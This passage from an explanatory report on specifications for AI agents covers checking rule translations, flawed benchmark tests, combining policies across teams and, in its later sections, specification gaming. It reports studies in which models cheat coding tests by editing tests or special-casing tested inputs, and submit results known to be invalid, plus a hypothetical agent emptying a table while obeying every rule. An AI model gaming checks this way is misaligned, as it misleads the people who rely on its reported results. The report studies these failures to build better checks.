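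A wrong "no" leaves the rule stricter than necessary, and only a wrong "yes" can make it too loose. The software also searches in the other direction, starting with loose formulas, for the strictest one that the sentence definitely implies. Any difference between the two results shows which cases are undecided, which is more useful to a compliance officer than a low confidence score. In the logging example, the only undecided case is the stage with no methods.

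The main experiment used 64 of Amazon's cloud safety properties. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent, so any error they shared would have gone unnoticed. For the other 20, an expert compared each choice with the behaviour of real deployments. The software never chose a formula that was too loose, and it matched the expert's reading 18 times. Voting chose a formula that was too loose five times. When the same language model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, it also chose one that was too loose five times, and it rejected every candidate in another six cases. This suggests that the smaller questions were easier to answer.

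A larger study of 152 sentences, mostly variations on the first set, had worse results. Acar and Goldweber report three unsafe choices and count the method as safe in 98% of cases. But in ten other cases every candidate was too loose, and the software didn't detect this because it assumes that the strictest candidates are safe. The researchers found these cases by hand and counted them as if the software had given no answer. A company using the software would have received a rule that was too loose in at least 13 of the 152 cases, or about 9%. The true number could be higher, since a language model chose which cases to inspect, and nobody checked the rest. The same model had written the candidates and judged the extra cases, so a single misreading could have affected all three steps.

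### Comparing the formula with a grammar

Clark and Katz check the model's formula without asking a language model for the verdict. Their program parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, and derives a formula for each reading it can interpret. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these. For example, "Every traveller has a manager who approves bookings" could mean that each traveller has some such manager, or that one manager approves bookings for everyone. The program accepts a formula equivalent to either reading and rejects any other. If it can't finish parsing the sentence or doesn't support the sentence's grammar, it gives no verdict.

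On the 2,000 pairs that the model judges found difficult, the program got every verdict right. It agreed with the reference answers for at least 99.7% of language models' translations on four benchmarks. When Clark and Katz used it to filter the premises of reasoning problems, every answer was correct, but the program answered only 26% to 70% of the problems, depending on the benchmark.

The high accuracy comes from a narrow setting. The benchmarks mostly contain simple, regular sentences, and Clark and Katz adapted the program to each one's conventions. The logic has no arithmetic and no operators for time, so it can't express a spending limit or a confirmation within 60 seconds. Even within those limits, the program confirms only that a formula is a possible reading of the sentence, and the speaker may have meant another. For a sentence of the form "Some A does not P", it accepted a formula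 meaning that no A does P. The grammar permits that reading, but few people would intend it. If the rule "Some refunds do not need approval" were read that way, no refund would need approval, which would be expensive.

### What faulty specifications have cost

A specification can be wrong even after expert review. In the AI coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs from real open-source projects, and hidden tests serve as the specification of a correct fix. Three experts reviewed each of its 500 problems in 2024 to screen out unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

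That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so the original review missed many faults. The audit covered only problems the model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too loose, because a loose test accepts wrong solutions and makes the model appear to have succeeded.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the flawed tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum discussion, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact class names of the original code.

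OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are flawed, a model with that score must have passed flawed tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. A model can pass a flawed task by guessing what the test's author had in mind, or by having seen the original code. A test that is too strict therefore lowers scores and also favours models that remember the answer over models that solve the problem.

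Formally verified software has had faults of this kind too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results. It found none in the verified protocols. Most came from false assumptions about the unverified software around the proofs, and a few were in the specifications.

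Language models can now produce such proofs easily, which makes errors in the statements being proved more important. For *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri gave a model 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones, with a verifier to check its proofs. When the model was free to choose how to translate each program and its specification into the verifier's language, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The verifier accepted the proofs, but they can't have been about the programs Lahiri had supplied. When Lahiri's system translated in separate stages, without knowledge of the verdict to be proved, it gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs and was right 92% of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong preconditions, which are the assumptions about which inputs a program must handle.

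Mathematicians have met the same problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that the formal and informal statements differed in more than half of the problems in a popular benchmark for automated theorem proving. Later that year Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős, which asks whether sums of distinct powers of certain numbers include every sufficiently large integer. The proof is valid for that formal version, but the version allowed the power zero, so the number 1 was always available. This made the problem much easier than a version that Erdős had published with three colleagues. Erdős's later wording fits either version, and he died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which he meant.

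## Do specifications written by different teams combine?

An agent usually works under rules from several teams. At a company where an AI agent books travel, the travel team knows about fares and hotels, the finance team sets spending limits, and the security team decides which data may leave the company. Even if each team has written exactly what it meant, the agent can overspend or get stuck because of how the rules interact. Two of Kumar and Jha's properties address this. Composability requires that combined specifications have a defined meaning and that a compiler detect conflicts before the agent runs. Conformity requires that shared terms mean the same thing everywhere.

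### Ways to combine rules

The simplest way to combine specifications is by conjunction. If one specification allows the behaviours in A₁ and another allows those in A₂, the combination allows A₁ ∩ A₂, the behaviours that both allow. Adding a specification can then only remove allowed behaviours, so no team can weaken another team's limits. If finance caps a hotel night at $300 and the travel team caps it at $250, the agent has to stay within $250, whichever team wrote its rule first.

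Conjunction works badly for lists of permissions. Suppose the travel team lists the search and booking tools, and finance lists the payment tool. If each list is treated as complete, it forbids the tools on the other, and the agent can't use any of them. The teams meant the agent to have all three. Policy languages therefore often take the union of the permissions and treat prohibitions separately, but they then need a rule for actions that are both permitted and prohibited.

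Policy languages differ in how they combine specifications written by different teams. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) compares several. In XACML, an older standard, policy writers choose a combining method for each set of policies. In Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, the result depends on the order in which the engine loads the policies. According to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), OPA's language has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so policy writers have to make up their own conventions. On either account, two teams that write OPA policies separately can't assume the policies will combine as intended.

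### Cedar's rules

Cedar, AWS's policy language, has one fixed method. It allows a request if at least one permission applies to it and no prohibition does. With P₁, P₂, … for the sets of requests that the permissions cover and F₁, F₂, … for those that the prohibitions cover,

allowed = (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ …) \ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

Cedar denies any request that no permission covers. The order of the policies makes no difference, because a union doesn't depend on order. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved that a prohibition always overrides a permission and that Cedar never allows a request without a permission. In their example, a to-do list application lets every user create a list but forbids interns to do so, so Cedar denies an intern's request to create one.

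A security team can therefore forbid foreign payments and know that no other team's permission will cancel the rule. But no other team can write an exception, so if the travel team has to pay a hotel in Lisbon, it must persuade the security team to add an "unless" clause to the prohibition.

Missing data can also disable a prohibition. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error during evaluation. Ignoring a permission is safe, since the request only loses a reason for approval. But suppose the security team forbids payments to hotels with a risk rating above 7, and one hotel's record has no rating. Cedar ignores the prohibition because it produces an error, and any permission to pay hotels then allows the payment. Cedar's optional validator can catch this before deployment if the team declares that ratings may be missing. However, the obvious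 correction, forbidding payments "if there is a rating and it is above 7", removes the error but still lets the agent pay the unrated hotel.

### Finding conflicts with a solver

Cutler and colleagues compare two sets of Cedar policies by translating both into logical formulas and having a solver search for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. In their to-do application, one rule permits users to create lists and view their own, and a separate rule forbids interns to create lists. They try replacing the second rule with an exception for interns in the first. The solver finds an intern who could view his own lists before the change but cannot afterward, because the exception covers both actions.

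They designed the language so that this search always gives a definite answer, with no missed differences and no false alarms. For example, Cedar has no general loops, and a policy can't store information about earlier requests. In their tests, the translation and search took 75 milliseconds on average, so a team could run the comparison after every edit.

The same method finds rules that have no effect. A permission is redundant if other permissions cover every request it allows, and dead if prohibitions cover every request it allows. In AWS's example of a dead permission, one policy allows gold customers refunds below $100, but another forbids refunds below $500 to gold and platinum customers, so no gold customer can get a refund under the first policy. AWS's agent service analyses the whole set of policies when a customer attaches it to a gateway, and rejects the set with an explanation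 if it finds such a conflict. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announces an open-source toolkit for people who use Cedar elsewhere.

A partial conflict is harder to classify. If the prohibition covered refunds below $90, the permission would still allow gold customers to get refunds of $90 to $99.99. The company might have intended that, or one team might have misunderstood the other. A tool can't treat every overlap as an error, because prohibitions are supposed to override permissions. It could list the overlaps with an example of each, but the teams would have to decide which ones they intended.

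Cedar's analysis also can't find conflicts that depend on earlier events. Two such conflicts can arise for the travel agent, one over timing and one over money.

### Three reasonable rules at 23:00

Suppose the finance team requires the user to confirm any large payment, and the agent can only ask for confirmation by message. The wellbeing team bars messages to the user between 22:00 and 07:00. The travel team requires the agent to pay for a reserved fare within two hours, before the airline releases it. At 23:00 the agent reserves an expensive fare on a replacement flight. It has to pay by 01:00 but can't ask for confirmation until 07:00, so nothing it does can satisfy all three rules.

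Any two of them are compatible:

| Rules in force | What the agent can do at 23:00 |
|---|---|
| Confirmation, no night messages | Wait until 07:00 and then ask |
| Confirmation, payment within two hours | Ask now and pay once the user confirms |
| No night messages, payment within two hours | Pay without asking |

A compiler that compared the specifications in pairs would therefore find no conflict. Checking all three together would also miss the problem if the solver can satisfy them with a trace in which the agent reserves a fare at noon. The compiler has to check whether the agent can comply in every situation that might arise. Tests during office hours would miss the conflict here, which occurs when the duty to pay begins between 22:00 and 05:00 and the two hours allowed for payment fall entirely within the quiet period.

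If each tool has a separate checker, the payment checker refuses the unconfirmed charge, the messaging checker refuses the message, and the airline releases the fare at 01:00. Each checker has applied its own rule correctly, so none reports a contradiction. In effect, the payment and messaging rules override the travel team's rule, although nobody decided that they should. This is the "silent override" that Kumar and Jha want composability to prevent.

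The company could allow night messages about payments that can't wait until morning, ask travellers in advance to approve replacement flights up to a set price, or let the fare lapse. Each solution changes a different team's rule. A solver can find the conflict but can't determine whether a traveller would rather be woken or miss the flight.

### Obligations and exceptions

The 23:00 conflict is harder to resolve than a conflict between a permission and a prohibition because it involves an obligation. An agent can comply with both a rule that permits a payment and a rule that forbids it by not paying, but if one rule requires the payment and another forbids it, the agent breaks a rule whatever it does. In a system that denies everything by default, a missing permission has the same effect as a prohibition, so the same kind of conflict would arise if the security team required the agent to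 report suspicious bookings to a fraud desk but nobody had given it permission to contact that desk.

Joshi and colleagues argue that Cedar and OPA can't properly represent such rules. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses a deontic policy language, which has separate constructs for permissions, prohibitions and obligations. It also has dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Policy authors can give one specific rule priority over another.

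Their main example is a bank's payments agent. One rule forbids the agent from making high-value payments. Another permits them with the treasury's approval, and a stated priority ranks this permission above the prohibition. The permission carries an obligation to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, and a dispensation waives the report for customers whom the law exempts. When the agent proposes a payment, the engine returns a verdict and any accompanying obligations. In preliminary measurements, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds.

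Joshi and colleagues say that engines with flat lists of rules can't express a similar policy on exporting data. This is too strong if it refers to the decisions themselves, because a Cedar author can forbid an export "unless" the agent has the right credential. But the owner of the prohibition has to make that edit, whereas in AgenticRei somebody can leave both rules alone and add a statement that one outranks the other. That is more convenient and easier to audit, but the security team can no longer determine what is forbidden by reading only its own prohibitions.

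Priorities set by different teams can also contradict one another. If one team ranks confirmation above the payment deadline, a second ranks the deadline above quiet hours, and a third ranks quiet hours above confirmation, the priorities form a cycle, so they don't settle the 23:00 conflict. Software could easily detect the cycle, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their language doesn't provide a way to analyze conflicts before deployment.

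AgenticRei also evaluates one action at a time. In another example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must notify the head of information security afterwards. If a different rule barred messages at night, the engine could approve the installation at 23:00, issue the obligation, and then refuse the notification. The prototype tracks each obligation's deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it. To prevent the problem, the engine would have to check, before permitting an action, that the agent can fulfil any obligation the action creates.

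### Two sessions and one budget

A single rule is enough to cause the conflict over money. Kumar and Jha's travel specification limits the charges in each session. Suppose the limit is $1,000, a traveller opens two sessions for the same trip, and the agent spends $900 in each. Both sessions satisfy the specification, but the agent has spent $1,800. The limits allow a total of up to $2,000 over two sessions and $10,000 over ten.

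The company could give each session $500 in advance, but the agent then couldn't buy a $700 flight in either session, even if the other spent nothing. A more flexible option is a shared ledger. Each session requests an allowance from the ledger before spending money, and the ledger keeps the total of all allowances within $1,000. The ledger has to check the total and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous requests for $900, because the full $1,000 would still be available when it checked each one.

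Engineers describe such arrangements with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees in return. In the definition that *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses, a component fulfils the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything. It is convenient to include those excused behaviours in G, and two contracts then compose as

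G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (everything outside G)

In the first line, the combined system keeps both guarantees. In the second, its surroundings must satisfy both assumptions, except in behaviours that the guarantees already rule out. This exception makes contracts useful because it lets one component's guarantee satisfy another's assumption.

For the travel budget, the ledger guarantees that the allowances b₁ and b₂ add up to at most $1,000. Each session guarantees that the amount it requests stays within its allowance, and the payment tool guarantees to charge exactly the amount requested. Together these imply

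c₁ + c₂ ≤ b₁ + b₂ ≤ $1,000

Separate teams can build the ledger, the agent and the payment tool without reading one another's code. They can also replace a component if the new contract refines the old one, meaning it assumes no more than the old contract and guarantees at least as much.

Contracts can go wrong when their assumptions are circular. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) notes that each component is part of the other's environment. Suppose the travel team guarantees that its agent will submit only confirmed charges if the payment tool accepts only confirmed charges, and the payment team guarantees that its tool will accept only confirmed charges if the agent submits only those. If the agent submits an unconfirmed charge and the tool accepts it, both assumptions are false, so both teams have kept their contracts. The composition formula is still correct, because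 the combined contract assumes that no such charge occurs, but nothing ensures that this assumption is true. The simplest solution is for the payment team to check every charge, whatever the agent does. Alternatively, each team can guarantee that its component behaves correctly at the first step, and at every later step as long as the other component has behaved correctly so far. By induction, neither component can then be the first to fail.

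When several teams specify one component, engineers combine the contracts by conjunction instead. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that for any two contracts, some contract refines both, but that this contract may be inconsistent, in which case no component can implement it. The rules at 23:00 have the same problem, so the company still needs to check that an agent could be built to satisfy the combined rules.

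### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

The guarantees in these examples are conditions on individual traces, such as a total that stays below a limit. If every trace of a component satisfies such a condition, the condition still holds after the component is connected to others, as long as the component's assumptions hold, because the connection only restricts which traces can occur. Some security properties are not conditions on individual traces. One is non-interference, a standard definition of confidentiality under which secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) reports that Daryl McCullough showed in the 1980s that systems with this property can lose it when connected.

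A classic kind of counterexample involves counting messages. Suppose an executive's assistant agent and a travel agent exchange confidential messages. Each sends a random number of them, as likely to be odd as even, and later publishes whether its total sent and received was odd or even. Either announcement alone reveals nothing about whether the executive made a secret request to the assistant, because the random messages hide it. If the two agents exchange seven messages and handle no others, both announce "odd". If the assistant also receives one secret request, its total is eight and it announces "even", while the travel agent still announces "odd". Anyone who compares the announcements learns about the request.

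Non-interference is a property of the whole set of traces. For every trace with a secret request, there must be another that looks the same from outside and lacks the request. Connecting two systems removes traces, and it can remove the ones that hid the secret. A checker that examines one trace at a time can't detect this loss. The problem matters for agents because many privacy rules resemble non-interference. One of Kumar and Jha's clauses for a hospital agent forbids information about one patient from appearing in another patient's session. A program can search each session for names and record numbers, but it may miss what somebody could infer by combining two agents' outputs. McCullough proposed replacing non-interference with a property called restrictiveness in systems that separate teams build.

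*Trust a Few* (2026) cites a proof by Guttman and Thayer that two security protocols are safe to combine if neither creates nor opens the other's encrypted messages. When protocols share keys, an attacker can design a second protocol to break the first. Cremers found that published protocols that share keys were often vulnerable to attacks using another protocol's messages. Similarly, two teams' specifications are unlikely to conflict if their agents share no tools, data or budget, but this is hard to arrange when the agents work for the same person. The two travel sessions shared a budget, and the three rules at 23:00 depended on the same sleeping user.

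### Contradictions within one document

A single document can contain the same conflicts, especially if it is long and in ordinary English. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec. They paired values from a list of 3,307, which includes "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and had language models write over 300,000 distinct scenarios that force a choice between the two. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

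The researchers then checked whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's document. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority verdict counted. All five models gave non-compliant or ambiguous answers in 1.1% of 1,000 scenarios chosen at random from the whole set, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose with disagreement, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

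Zhang and colleagues take these cases as signs of a faulty specification. If five models try different approaches and all fail, there may be no approach that complies. For example, they found a conflict between the instruction to "assume best intentions" and the restrictions on dangerous information. When a user asks for information that could help either a researcher or a criminal, answering may break the restrictions and refusing may break the instruction.

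This is good evidence that the document contains tensions, but weaker evidence of strict contradictions. Whether the two principles contradict each other depends on how they combine. If the model has to satisfy both, that may be impossible, but if safety restrictions have priority, the model can comply by refusing. All five models may also fail because of a weakness they share, since they come from the same company. The rates don't apply to ordinary use because the researchers designed every scenario to create a conflict.

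The verdicts also varied between judges. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if an objection from any one judge counted. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the same principles. In one case, two judges had the same text but interpreted factual accuracy differently. A parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories.

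### The same word with different meanings

Teams can disagree about what a term means in a formal specification, and a solver won't detect it. Suppose the travel team uses "customer" for the person who travels, and finance uses it for the company that pays. Finance sets a limit of $5,000 a day per customer. The travel team forbids the agent to show one customer's bookings to another. These rules don't conflict under either definition.

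The combined specification can still be wrong, because logical consistency shows only that some behaviour satisfies the text, not that the teams would accept that behaviour. If the agent uses the travel team's definition of "customer" throughout, a company with 30 travelling employees can spend $150,000 a day. If it uses finance's definition, all 30 employees belong to one customer, so the privacy rule no longer stops one employee from seeing that a colleague has booked a hotel beside a cancer clinic.

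Checking types catches only some of these mistakes. Cedar's validator compares policies with a schema that lists the kinds of people, objects and attributes in an application, so it can report an attribute that doesn't exist. But if one team records payments in whole dollars and another in cents, the validator will accept a limit of 1,000 that one team reads as $1,000 and the other as $10, because both teams use whole numbers.

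Shared vocabularies go further by letting one rule cover a whole category of data. Joshi and colleagues use ontologies, which are formal lists of concepts and their relations. In their example, a pediatric oncology record is a kind of health record, which is a kind of protected health information. A hospital can write a single rule forbidding agents to read protected health information, and the engine applies it to every type of record in that category. If the hospital later adds genetic test results to the category, the rule covers them without an edit. With separate lists, each team would have to add the new type itself, and any team that forgot would leave it unprotected.

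Ready-made vocabularies for medicine (SNOMED CT) and finance (FIBO) are a good starting point, but Joshi and colleagues note that the financial ones have no built-in concept of how much autonomy an agent may have, and write their own small vocabulary for their examples. A company would likewise have to add its own terms and pay somebody to classify its data. A mistake in a shared vocabulary also spreads to the rules that use it. If a data engineer tidying up the categories moves appointment records out of protected health information, every privacy rule that relies on that category stops covering them, even though nobody has edited a rule.

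A single definition can also remove a distinction that one team needs. Sales may count only people with current contracts as customers, while billing also counts people with lapsed contracts because it still owes some of them refunds. If both adopt the sales definition, a rule against deleting customers' payment records no longer protects people who are waiting for refunds. If both adopt the billing definition, the sales agent may keep offering discounts to people who left years ago. The teams would do better to keep both concepts under different names, such as "active customer" and "account holder".

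Teams can preserve such distinctions by keeping separate vocabularies and translating between them, but the number of translations grows quickly. With ten teams, 45 pairs of definitions have to agree, compared with ten if each team translates to one shared vocabulary. A reasonable compromise is to share only the terms that teams use with each other, such as "customer", "payment" and "confirmed", and leave the rest local. Before two teams rely on a shared term, they can each classify the same 50 records, including awkward ones like a lapsed contract or an employee who pays for a colleague's flight. If both definitions are formal, a solver can search for a record on which they differ, as solvers do when comparing two sets of Cedar policies.

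## Does a specification hold against a system that games it?

An agent can satisfy every term of a combined specification that two teams have agreed on and still produce a result that is useless to them. In one of Kumar and Jha's examples, a hospital agent must support every dose it suggests with at least one citation from an approved collection of pharmacology texts. A checker can block a dose that has no citation, but it lets through one that cites an approved text about a different drug. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. It doesn't require bad intent, since the agent may have cited the wrong text because it came first in a search.

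### What a threat model covers

Kumar and Jha argue that if a specification holds only when the agent cooperates, it describes intended behaviour but does not constrain actual behaviour. They therefore want each specification to include a threat model that treats the agent itself as the adversary, as the one for the warehouse does.

They describe the result as a set of constraints on outcomes that hold whatever the agent does. This is attractive because nobody has to work out the agent's intentions. If the checker blocks a second current address for a customer, it doesn't matter whether a bug, an injected instruction or sabotage produced it. But this protects only against attempts to break the clauses, and the warehouse specification leaves an adversary a lot of room to do damage while obeying all of them.

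### The holes in the warehouse specification

The specification has three clauses:

1. For every customer number in the table, exactly one row is current.
2. Every row's start date is before its end date, and no two rows for the same customer overlap.
3. Each customer's rows follow one another without gaps.

The runtime must reject any write that would violate one of them. (In practice it has to check whole transactions. Recording a move takes two writes, one to close the old row and one to add the new one, and the table violates the first clause in between.)

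If the list of customer numbers comes from the table itself, as the notation suggests, an empty table satisfies all three clauses. The agent can also empty the table one row at a time without violating any of them. For a customer with three rows, it deletes the oldest, then the next, then the current one. After each of the first two deletions, the remaining rows include one current row and have no gaps. After the third, the customer's number is no longer in the table, so no clause applies to that customer.

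A test for vacuous clauses would catch the empty table, because the first clause would still hold if "exactly one" were changed to "exactly seven". But if even one customer remains in the table, that change makes the clause false, so a table that has lost all its other customers passes the test.

The agent can also exploit the specification without deleting anything. If it records a move by overwriting the address in the current row, the table still has one current row for that customer, valid dates and no gaps. The specification therefore accepts a table that preserves no history, even though its purpose is to preserve history. It also accepts wrong addresses and customers who don't exist. Tests with altered tables could have exposed these holes, but only if the tester had thought of the right alterations.

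Extra clauses can close most of them:

| What the agent does | Clause that rules it out | What the clause relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Omits or deletes customers | Every customer in the billing system is in the table | The agent can't edit the billing system |
| Invents customers | Every customer in the table is in the billing system | The agent can't edit the billing system |
| Records a wrong current address | The current address matches the billing system | The billing system is right |
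| Overwrites or deletes history | A row never changes after the agent writes it, except that the agent may close it once | The checker can compare the table before and after each write |

The last clause prevents the agent from correcting a typo or erasing a customer's data when the law requires it, so someone must have the authority to make exceptions. The comparisons with billing need a deadline, because the table is out of date from when a customer reports a move until the agent records it. They also need an alert, because a checker that blocks bad writes can't make an idle agent load a missing customer.

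The threat model must also change to state that the agent can write to the customer table but not to the billing system. If the company later has the same agent tidy up the billing data, the agent can delete a customer from both places and satisfy every clause again.

Even if the agent can't change the billing system, the specification still has a gap, because loading a warehouse usually involves merging duplicate records. Suppose billing has a "J. Smith" and a "Jane Smith" at the same address, who may be one person or a mother and daughter. A rule against merging would leave real duplicates in place, and a rule that allows merging would let a careless agent combine two people's records. Comparing the table with billing can't show whether they are the same person, because billing doesn't contain that information, so someone has to ask them.

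### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that becomes less reliable when someone tries to maximise it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

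A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be its average total reward under the true reward function, which measures what people want, and J₂(π) its average total under a proxy that stands in for it. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are available policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A system that switches from π′ to π therefore improves its score while making the real result worse.

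Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

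This changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 by both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so it scores 0.4 by the proxy and 1.4 by the true measure. The first robot now gets the higher proxy score despite doing less cleaning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds whenever the available policies include some policy and all small changes to its action probabilities. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't avoid this result, because that set also contains such small changes.

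The proof is short for systems that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. If the true reward and the proxy never conflict, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. A system can choose the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, and by varying λ it can reach every value in between. Any other policy π therefore has the same true value as the mixture at λ = α and the same proxy value as the mixture at λ = β. If α were less than β, the mixture at λ = (α + β)/2 would have a higher true value than π but a lower proxy value, which is a conflict. The same argument rules out α > β, so α = β for every policy and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

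Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that theorem that excludes sets of policies differing along only one dimension. It also shows that an agent planning with an imperfect world model faces a similar problem, because the model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

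A pass-or-fail rule is a reward of 1 or 0, and the definition is lenient when applied to single outcomes. The warehouse rules give the correct table and the empty table the same score, so they never score the empty one higher. If every outcome is either acceptable or unacceptable, a rule scores a bad outcome above a good one only when it passes the bad one and fails the good one, which makes it both too loose and too strict. But a rule that is only too loose gives the agent no reason to choose the correct table, so the choice may depend on something else, such as which table takes less work.

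The theorem matters more when developers train an agent to pass as often as possible. Suppose an agent that loads the data properly passes 80% of the time, because it sometimes makes mistakes, and an agent that empties the table always passes. Training on the pass rate then favours the second. In principle, the only pass-or-fail rule that is safe from such reversals is one that accepts exactly the acceptable outcomes, and nobody has one for the warehouse. (The theorem assumes finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so for a rule about order and time, the state has to include the relevant history.)

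A specification is therefore safer as a limit than as a training target. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the system optimises the proxy. Taking away the warehouse agent's permission to delete rows, for example, restricts its available policies.

They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. Their definition counts reversals that training is very unlikely to find, such as one where a dishwashing robot neglects the dishes and solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the warehouse, the reference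 could be the script that the agent replaced. A company would probably care more about whether the agent is worse than the old script than about whether a reversal exists.

### How often models exploit their tests

Software tests are pass-or-fail specifications, and researchers have measured how often AI models pass them without doing the task. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in time a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test set as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it counted cheating:

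| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Transformer notes that the first would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the last is more than 20 times as long. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any public model it had tested with the same software. METR says that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, but that METR changed no conclusions as a result.

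METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that a task disallows. The second breaks a rule that no program enforced, so the figures don't measure gaming alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, offer a way to separate the two. They altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions and told models that the instructions took priority, so a model could pass only by cheating. On realistic software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%.

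Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. Making the tests read-only prevents editing but does not stop models from gaming them with special-case code. This restriction was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

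Rates of reward hacking vary widely in other experiments. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents did machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks whose shortcuts were less artificial and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. These figures don't measure how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that made cheating possible or necessary.

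Telling a model not to cheat works unevenly. A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on Zhong and colleagues' short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the software projects. Prompts about validity reduced the rate in *BAITBENCH* by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions, so good behaviour on easy tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on hard ones.

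### Checks the agent hasn't seen

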